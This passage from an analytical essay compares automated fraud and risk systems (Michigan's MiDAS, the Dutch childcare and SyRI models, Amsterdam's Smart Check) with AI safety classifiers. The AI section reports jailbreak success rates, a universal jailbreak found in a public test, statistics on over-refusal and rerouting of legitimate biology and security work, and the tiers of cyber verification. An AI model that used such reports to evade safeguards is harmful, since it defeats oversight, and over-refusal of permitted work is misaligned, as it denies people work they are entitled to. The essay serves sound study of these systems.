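|---|---|---|
| First review, automatic findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, automatic findings | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, cases also referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first results stood, about 75% of the remaining automatic findings were wrong. At the 93% error rate, 7% of the system's findings were right, half the 14% rate for the imaginary bank's alarms in the first section.

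A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It could fairly ask them to repay the money, but not to pay a fraud penalty. The agency reversed other determinations because evidence was missing. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of reversals among the cases with some staff involvement to the spreading of wages, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers were slow to do so, so some people who had committed fraud probably had their determinations reversed too.

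The 44% is a warning for anyone who relies on human review. Investigators had looked at those cases, and nearly half of the findings still failed. Staff could decide cases themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software, so a claimant who had not replied was guilty either way. (The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with.)

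Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, while claimants did not appeal another 62,784. The review reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the unappealed cases, so the low number of appeals was not evidence that the original decisions were accurate.

### Whether to blame machine learning

MiDAS followed "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded. It did not learn from data and had no score or threshold. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When FAST and CSG argued that automatic decision-making was a "myth" because the software used no artificial intelligence, the court replied that they had missed the point, since the claimants' complaint was about rigid rules and inadequate notice.

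Rules like these are easy to inspect, and at least one person objected to them. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system found fraud too often. A few weeks later, the Department of Labor warned that automated systems are not allowed to make such findings, and she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

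Checking 100 early MiDAS findings by hand would probably have stopped the system, because about 85 of them would have been wrong. The agency could have done this without access to the algorithm, and the same check works equally well on rules and trained models. A ban on machine learning would not have stopped MiDAS, because it used rules.

Missing real fraud is also expensive. During the COVID-19 pandemic the same agency paid billions of dollars to fraudsters, Bridge Michigan reported, and a late 2023 audit identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. Most of these payments could be found by comparing records, as MiDAS did in its first step.

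### Bauserman's lawsuit

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It later read the evidence he had sent, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He and others sued under the state constitution, which forbids the state to take property without due process of law, meaning fair notice and a chance to reply.

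The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court held that the six-month time limit ran from the day the state first took a person's money. Only people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could join, which excluded anyone whose refund the agency had seized in the spring of 2014, long before it admitted any problem. In 2022 the court decided 4–3 that victims could claim damages even though no statute provided for them. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature could create such a right.

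The state then agreed to pay $20 million, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed a claim, and each got back more than the state had seized. They received an average of $1,923 for their losses plus $1,139 each, and 969 of them also received an average of $4,131 for hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction.

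The settlement was good for those people, but they were about one in sixteen of the 49,910 in the agency's review. Others received refunds without suing; the agency said in 2017 that it was returning more than $20.8 million. The supervisors did not have to pay. In June 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for them because the procedures had not violated any clearly established law, according to the summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). By the end of 2020, Michigan had banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified.

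### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from 33.3% for high earners to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards, so honest parents often have to repay some of the money. The Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration runs the scheme.

In the spring of 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had been using fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits, and politicians demanded tougher action. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, the Ministry of Finance arranged €25 million for extra checks on condition that the department recoup that sum every year by cutting payments made in error. This gave the department a financial reason to find mistakes.

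That year it also adopted a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, drawing on an investigation that the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in July 2020. Developers trained it on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model checked each new application against several dozen indicators and added up points. The department approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the parents with the highest scores and passed their files to a civil servant, who could ask for more documents and label a parent a fraudster.

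The civil servant did not see why the score was high. Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong often got no answer. Michigan's claimants received bad notices, but these at least named the employer or the weeks in question.

The model estimated the chance that a form was incorrect, and forms are incorrect for many innocent reasons. A parent who had misread the instructions could score as high as one committing fraud. The department could have used the same scores to find parents who seemed likely to make mistakes, phone them and help them fill in the form.

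One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and not being Dutch raised the score. The Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a model that gives people points for not being Dutch is scoring them by nationality, even if it doesn't distinguish between other nationalities. The indicator may have made the scores more accurate, for instance if people who read little Dutch made more mistakes on the form, but that would be a reason to improve the form.

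Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reported that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks.

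### One missing signature

Once officials had selected a parent, they applied a rule known as "all or nothing". If the parent had paid only part of the required personal contribution, or a contract lacked a signature, the department reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

Suppose two families each have €12,000 of childcare costs, and each has left €100 of its own share unpaid. The poorer family receives a benefit covering 96% of its costs, or €11,520, and the richer one 33.3%, or about €4,000. For the same mistake, the rule makes each family repay its full benefit, which has already gone to the childcare provider.

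A second rule made this worse. Amnesty found that if officials had labelled parents as fraudsters and the parents owed more than €3,000, the department assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. It thus treated the large debts that "all or nothing" produced as evidence of bad faith. These parents could not get a repayment plan based on their income and had to pay in 24 equal instalments. For the poorer family that is €480 a month, as much as its share of the childcare for a year. Those who could not pay risked losing their cars and homes. Officials later told a minister that they had rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans because of supposed intent or negligence, and that this often affected the people with the largest debts and lowest incomes.

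### The model, the law and the officials

Amnesty calls the algorithm a small though important part of the Dutch scandal, and the inquiry's report assigns most of the blame to people.

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for benefit disputes, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office had to process claims mechanically and exceptions would disrupt that, and Parliament passed the law without the clause. Even so, the law did not require an "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer told the tax administration that it could reduce the allowance in proportion to the error and ought to judge each case separately. He called the strict, all-or-nothing reading merely "arguable". Officials chose the strict reading, and the Council of State upheld it until October 2019.

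Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare provider under suspicion, before examining any of them individually. Senior staff discussed this as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach. The ratio was an assumption about how many of the parents were guilty, and the inquiry found no figures to support it. In CAF 11, the case that first drew attention, investigators concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation. The risk model played no part in these parents coming under suspicion, which happened because of the provider they used.

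Most of the financial ruin came from the repayment rules. Under "all or nothing", officials would have demanded a year's allowance back over a missing signature even without the model. If that rule had not existed, a parent whom the model wrongly selected would have faced a delay, some paperwork and perhaps a bill for €100. The model did cause a separate harm, discrimination, because it made parents without Dutch citizenship more likely to be put through this process. The inquiry left nationality and risk profiles to the Data Protection Authority, and Amnesty concentrated on the model's design, so neither set out to count how many of the ruined parents the model had selected.

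The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. That December, the Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. In 2024 the Dutch House of Representatives published the report of a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). The inquiry looked at anti-fraud policy more widely and blamed both stricter laws and cuts that left people with less help completing their forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

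### The court ruling against SyRI

A Dutch court had meanwhile ruled on a different system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). It let public bodies pool data on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and run a risk model to flag those who might be committing fraud. Towns used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state over it.

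On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the state could use new technology for it, but objected that nobody could check the system. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour, and it did not automatically tell people that they had received a high score. The court therefore could not verify whether the model discriminated against people in poor areas, and concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between its benefits and the intrusion on private life.

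The state defended secrecy with the same argument that spam fighters use, but the argument is much weaker here because a benefit claimant can't test variants as a spammer can. A claimant would have to change a recorded address, debt or employer, and other agencies hold those records. Publishing the indicators would help some cheats, but far fewer than publishing a spam filter's indicators would. The court held that a risk report by itself has a significant effect on someone's private life, even though the score could lead only to an investigation. The government did not appeal.

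### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam then tried to build a system, Smart Check, that would avoid these faults. It was meant to examine applications for social assistance, the basic benefit for people with no other income, and pick out those that deserved investigation. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in June 2025 with the city's cooperation.

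The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as past benefit claims and assets, and left out nationality, gender and age. They trained it on the results of past investigations. The city also consulted experts and a council of benefit recipients, and the council opposed the idea.

Although the model did not use nationality, in the first tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. This can happen because the characteristics it was allowed to use are correlated with nationality. For example, people who have recently moved to a country may have had more addresses.

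The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. A standard version of the method works as follows. Suppose 1,000 past investigations include 400 of non-Dutch applicants and 600 of Dutch ones, and investigators found a problem in 240 cases in each group. The rate is 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, so a model will learn to suspect anything that marks a person as non-Dutch. To remove the link, the developer gives each type of case a weight:

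$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

A non-Dutch applicant with a problem gets a weight of $0.4 \times 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.8$, and one without a problem gets $0.4 \times 0.52 / 0.16 = 1.3$. Dutch applicants get 1.2 and about 0.87, respectively. In the weighted data, 48% of each group has a problem, so nationality no longer predicts the outcome.

The correction worked on the old data. In 2023 the city tested Smart Check for about three months on some 1,600 live applications, alongside its usual process. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. The new applicants evidently differed from those in the old investigations, so the weights that had corrected the bias in the old data did not correct it in the pilot. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications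 that deserved investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

The case for ending Amsterdam's pilot was that the model was meant to be fairer and more accurate than the staff, and the city had found no evidence that it was either. Ending it left the choice of whom to investigate with staff, who can also be biased. A single pilot in one city can't prove that no one can build a fair system of this kind, and splitting 1,600 applications by nationality and gender leaves small groups in which chance matters. Unlike Michigan, Amsterdam compared its system with real outcomes before anyone's benefit depended on it.

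### Recent cases elsewhere

Few welfare agencies have been as cautious as Amsterdam, and some of the oldest errors keep recurring. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income over fortnights. The same calculation made Michigan's claimants look dishonest. Robodebt was unlawful, and the government settled a first class action in 2020. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

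In Britain, the tax authority HMRC stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families in 2025 because travel records seemed to show that they had left the country for good. The records were missing many return journeys. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where British officials do not record arrivals. Like MiDAS, the scheme drew conclusions about people from missing data and left them to prove those conclusions wrong. HMRC apologised and said it would give families a month to reply before stopping payments.

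Dutch agencies still use data to decide whom to check. On 8 May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

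## Safety classifiers in AI models

A safety classifier is a program, separate from the main AI model, that scores a conversation and can cut off the model's answer. AI companies use these classifiers to keep their models from helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, whereas a welfare agency's anti-fraud system protects public money. The companies have described the stakes in those terms from the beginning. They also train the models to refuse such requests, but some users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway.

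### The first published design

Spam filters learn from mail that users have already sorted. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, instead generated their examples. They first wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that, for instance, permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote both permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and software translated and reworded them for variety. To cover a new threat, the company can add a rule and generate new examples.

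One classifier checks the user's prompt. After each word or part of a word the model writes, another estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

Anthropic invited outsiders to break a strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

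| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts that worked | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing needed to run the model | | 23.7% more |

Anthropic noted that the increase in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It amounted to only 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. If the estimate is right, a million conversations would include 3,800 extra refusals.

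A success rate of 4.4% is also high enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the system for a week. It held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic replied that a real attacker would have no automatic grader to confirm that the answers were good. It also said that in real use it could watch for and investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and from then on it was considering suspicious accounts as well as suspicious prompts.

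### Cheaper screening

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check that reduces both refusals and computing. The first stage screens every exchange with a very small calculation that reuses numbers the main model has already produced. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, which considers the question and the answer together. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user.

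Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in live traffic and added about 1% to the computing. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an earlier two-stage version, though only with a lot of effort. Evasion has drawbacks here, as it does for spammers, because some jailbreaks make the model's answers less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of PhD-level science fell from 74% to 32% under such jailbreaks.

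Most of the flags are probably still wrong. Suppose ten exchanges in every million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches all ten. At a 0.05% false positive rate, it also stops about 500 harmless exchanges, so only about 2% of its flags are right. Few people would notice these errors because the filter is so narrow.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also screens exchanges in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), small, fast classifiers select which ones a slower reasoning system will assess, sometimes in the background to avoid delaying the answer.

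### From blocked answers to approved users

At first, the filters covered little and applied to everyone equally. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, Anthropic told customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters blocked only a narrow category of weapons-related help and sometimes stopped legitimate requests.

According to AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with classifiers that scan each request for dangerous cybersecurity content. Anthropic would block work with almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware, whoever asked for it. It would also block work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a software flaw, but defenders could apply to have this block removed. From then on, the same request could get a different result depending on who sent it.

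The same month, Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. In June it released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the selected organisations. Anthropic said they were the same underlying model at the same price, with some safeguards lifted on Mythos. The two products differed in which classifiers were switched on and whom the company had approved to use them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had held that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

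When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older and weaker model answers it, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch it applied to offensive cybersecurity, to most questions about biology and chemistry, and to "distillation", the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argued that rivals in authoritarian countries could release the copied abilities without safeguards. That may be true, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business, unlike blocking a request for a nerve gas recipe.

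Fallbacks happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges, but the classifiers were clearly intervening much more often than in January. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The classifiers worked against the obvious attacks. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning and carrying out cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic conceded that preventing them all was probably impossible.

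US government decisions also affected access to the models. Anthropic suspended both models for a time after the launch, and Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5 once the United States had lifted export controls.

### The safety margin

The false positives were mainly in biology. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about symptoms and lab results, and students could ask about biology for their courses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

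Anthropic publicly explained that researchers often have to work with dangerous materials to make useful products. Live vaccines require growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning harm can therefore make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give such a person abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that the result could be catastrophic. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier.

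Under the rule for card payments, a bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds $C/(L+C)$. Applied to an AI model, this rule can give a very low cut-off. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $C = \$20$ and helping a real attacker does an average of $L = \$20$ million in damage. The cut-off is then one in a million, and almost any question about a pathogen exceeds it. The fallback lowers the cut-off further. If getting a weaker answer instead of a refusal costs the user only $2, the company should divert anything with a chance above one in ten million. The fallback therefore reduces the harm each error does to a user, but also justifies making more errors.

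These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on them. For a drug company whose project stalls, a wrong refusal might cost $20,000, and the cut-off would rise to about one in a thousand. $L$ counts only the damage that the block prevents. If an attacker could get the same help from another company's model, blocking it at Anthropic would prevent very little, so the case for blocking depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that Fable offers help unavailable elsewhere. A bank pays for the fraud it lets through, but most of the harm from a weapon or a stalled drug project would fall on people outside the AI company, so the company's own losses are a poor measure of either harm.

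By September, Fable 5.1 had replaced Fable 5. Anthropic said in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at it, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless work. The classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5. The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

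### Who can get the blocked abilities

A company can also reduce errors by finding out who is asking. A request to write an exploit is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a known testing firm, but the classifier can't identify the firm from the words alone. Gmail's separate treatment of verified political campaigns rests on a similar idea. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers on 6 October 2026 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The conditions below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

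| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Identity check, account security, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of testing expertise | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access still blocks |
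| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Members must agree to data retention, and staff can review automated flags. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access (Anthropic). According to an approval letter that the software company Fintable (2026) published in September, ransomware development and similar work stay blocked after approval, and approved users may sometimes be blocked from legitimate work too.

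A rejected applicant keeps access to the general models and can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic's guide includes no appeal to anyone else, and the company may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The guide lists target times for decisions but not how many applications are rejected.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users can switch on a mode with fewer refusals. Individuals need an eligible paid plan, a government ID and a physical security key, and those who don't comply go back to the standard model, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

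Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field more permissive biology safeguards. Approval in cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology. OpenAI's equivalent is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a biologist at a start-up without one can't join. OpenAI checks the institutions' biosafety and security controls, and admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

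### Researchers on the wrong side

The writer at AppSec Santa was researching a worm, a self-spreading malicious program, that targeted Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and the block stopped Claude Code from discussing it. When Fable 5 came out in June, researchers objected strongly to the rerouting of questions on biology, chemistry and security, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

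Complaints on OpenAI's user forum are more about the checks on people than about the classifiers. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described immediately passing Anthropic's verification, then failing OpenAI's as an individual even though the identity check had succeeded. Support staff had no way to escalate the case. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported losing approved access in July 2026 because the account had left an eligible paid plan. The user bought a new plan as instructed but could not get verified again. An earlier post, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, describes a user who submitted identity documents and was refused without a reason.

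A few angry posts aren't enough to show how often this happens, and some of these cases may be software faults. The applicants couldn't tell whether theirs were. At least two of them got the same message: "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." This covers both a broken identity check and a deliberate rejection, so applicants don't know whether to send better documents, report a bug or give up. A message that distinguished the two would reveal very little to an attacker.

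Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares these schemes with banks' "know your customer" checks, which give riskier customers closer scrutiny. The comparison is a good one, and banks' mistakes recur here. An established company with certificates and a compliance department can produce the required evidence in an afternoon. A student who wants to practise writing exploits cannot apply for Red Team Access as an individual and would need a university to apply. A small security firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells to clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

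### How far this is a gatekeeper

A spam filter's operator learns of a false negative within hours, because the recipient sees the message and complains. When a safety classifier lets a weapons recipe through, nobody complains, and the company may find it later in stored logs or never. The company therefore has to set its thresholds with hardly any real examples of the failure it fears most. For the same reason, AI companies can't let more harmful content through to avoid blocking legitimate requests, as Gmail did when it accepted more spam in the inbox to protect good mail.

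For most people, Fable's classifiers are not gatekeepers. They lose little when a classifier errs, since a weaker but still capable model answers, and they can use another company's model. By the four tests, the classifiers come closer to being gatekeepers for professional biologists and security testers, for whom the weaker model may be useless. These users can try a competitor, as the researcher with Anthropic's approval did, but OpenAI asks for similar proof and may refuse without giving its reasons. If they reapply, the company that rejected them decides again. Other firms also act on the decision. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud still needs Anthropic's approval to have the safeguards lowered.

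Anthropic's guide asks a testing firm with no accreditation and no credit for a published flaw to have a business registration at least a year old. A firm that two able people founded eight months ago would not qualify on that basis. It may get Defense Access, but it could not use the model to write exploits, as its established competitors can. It could reapply after seven days, but its registration would still be about four months short of the requirement.

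## Early signs that the stakes had changed

If an AI safety classifier leads Anthropic to wrongly turn away a young firm, the firm may lose a contract. Nobody has yet documented a more serious error by such a classifier. The older systems have longer records. For each one, the table gives the year it came into use, its first serious recorded error, and the first time an outside body with authority over the operator intervened.

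| System | First use | First documented serious error | First binding outside response | Years from use to error | Years from error to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email blocklists | 1997 | 1999, MIT's mail blocked | 2000, court order protecting Yesmail | 2 | 1 |
| Gmail's spam filter | 2004 | 2020, gap between the parties (cause disputed) | None | 16 | – |
| Facebook and YouTube moderation | By 2011 | 2017, Syrian war archives removed | 2021, Oversight Board ruling on one post | 6 or more | 4 |
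| Photo scanning | 2009 | 2021, father reported to police | None in his case | 12 | – |
| Card scores and account screening | 1992 | 2013, accounts refused over bounced cheques | 2014, Capital One's agreement with New York | 21 | 1 |
| Michigan's MiDAS | 2013 | 2014, refunds and wages seized | 2015, federal warning against automatic fraud findings | 1 | 1 |
| Dutch risk model | 2013 | 2016, applicants scored by citizenship | 2019, top court drops "all or nothing" | 3 | 3 |
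| AI safety classifiers | By 2025 | None | None | – | – |

These are the dates of the earliest good records. The earliest errors may have come much earlier, so the long intervals are upper limits. Banks must have refused honest cardholders from 1992 onwards, but issuers don't publish how often, so the bank entry comes from account screening.

Even so, serious errors appeared sooner in the welfare systems than in most of the others. Michigan and the Netherlands installed theirs to judge claims, and serious errors followed within one year in Michigan and three in the Netherlands. Apart from blocklists, the systems that began with spam, stolen cards or copies of known pictures ran for at least six years before anyone recorded a comparable error. By then their operators could point to years of good results.

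The courts' earliest responses protected bulk mailers with lawyers but did little for most of the people affected, and nothing for a small college with a stray relay. On 18 July 2000 a federal judge in Chicago temporarily barred MAPS from listing Yesmail, a marketing company with a database of 12 million email accounts, Computerworld (2000) reported. MAPS wanted Yesmail to make every subscriber confirm by replying to an email. Yesmail feared that a listing could lead as many as 20,000 internet providers to block it. Another marketer, Exactis, had about 150 mail servers on the list and won a similar order, according to InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS*. A judge refused to grant one to the online research firm Harris Interactive, according to ClickZ's *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*.

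Several outside bodies took up the complaints about Gmail, but none imposed any obligation on Google. The Federal Election Commission only permitted the company's pilot. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman sent a warning but opened no investigation, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Google, unlike an airline, is not a "common carrier" under California law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026).

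### Eight signs, tested against the cases

Eight signs might have warned people sooner. In the next table, a sign is marked "before" if someone could have observed it before the error listed above, "later" if in the same year or afterwards, and "not seen" if no source on the case reports it. AI models have no serious error to date the signs against, so their column shows only whether each sign is present.

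| Sign | Blocklists | Gmail | Facebook, YouTube | Photo scanning | Banks | Benefits | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost something irrecoverable | Later | Disputed | Later | Later | Later | Later | Not seen |
| Affected person cannot override | Before | Not seen | Before | Before | Before | Before | For some users |
| Other institutions act on the output | Before | Not seen | Not seen | Before | Before | Before | Present |
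| Target moves to contested content or types of people | Later | Not seen | Before | Before | Before | Before | Present |
| Powerful parties get exemptions | Later | Later | Later | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Present |
| A trade grows up in getting past the system | Later | Later | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
| Operator dismisses errors as glitches | Later | Not seen | Later | Later | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen |
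| Appeals lag behind decisions | Before | Later | Later | Later | Before | Later | Present |

### What people could have seen in advance

In five of the six groups with a recorded error, people had lost the power to override the system before that error. Mail servers that consulted a blocklist refused messages before recipients could see them, and under MiDAS, people who did not respond were presumed guilty from its first day. The settings or the procedure showed this loss before any error occurred. The exception is Gmail, where users can still move a message out of the spam folder and serious harm is hardest to prove. That fits the idea that the override matters, though one exception is weak evidence.

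Another early sign was the number of institutions acting on a decision. MAPS made its list for others to use and could not control how they used it. *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier* (1999), the Berkman Center's notes on the 1999 Harvard class, records a student asking Vixie whether someone might turn his methods against other kinds of speech. He replied that some governments were already using his system to block speech, and that he didn't feel good about it. Each additional institution is another place where someone has to undo a mistake. Google kept the San Francisco father's account closed even after the police cleared him. This sign would have missed the damage to the Syrian archives, however, because YouTube did all of it alone.

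Spam blocklists kept their name while their targets changed. By 1999 MAPS was listing people who sold spamming software, even if they had never sent spam. ORBS, which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand, went further and also listed servers that blocked his automated probes, whether or not he could show that they were open relays, according to Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001). After a dispute he listed Suespammers.org, a group that campaigned for laws against spam, so his own subscribers could no longer reach its site.

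Two New Zealand providers, Actrix and Xtra Mail, sued Brown after he listed them on ORBS for blocking his probes, reportedly with no evidence of an open relay. On 24 May 2001 the High Court ordered him to remove Xtra Mail's servers. Brown said ORBS's policy was to list anyone who threatened it. John Oliver, a systems administrator in San Diego, complained that subscribers expected a list of open relays "and nothing else" but also got anyone Brown had fallen out with. Both kinds of entry produced the same answer to a lookup, so subscribers' mail servers had no way to distinguish them.

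In other cases, the systems changed what they looked for before anyone recorded harm. Photo scanning moved from finding copies of known pictures to making guesses about new ones. Banks went from screening out fraudsters to screening out customers who might cost them money. The Dutch model added points to the scores of people who were not Dutch. At YouTube, only weeks separated the change from the reported harm. Google announced its extremism classifier in June 2017, and activists reported removals in July.

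A rough test of a question given to a classifier is whether two strangers with the same information would agree on the answer. They would nearly always agree on whether one photo is a copy of another, but they might well disagree about whether a film of an execution is propaganda or evidence. A classifier trained on one side's answers will repeat them at scale. AI companies have partly moved from judging requests to judging the people who make them, so they have to decide who counts as an honest security tester.

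### Signs that came too late

An irrecoverable loss is a poor early sign because by then the harm has already happened. People could have asked earlier what was the worst step the system could trigger. In Michigan, the procedure ended with seizing wages, so they could have known the answer before the system processed its first claim.

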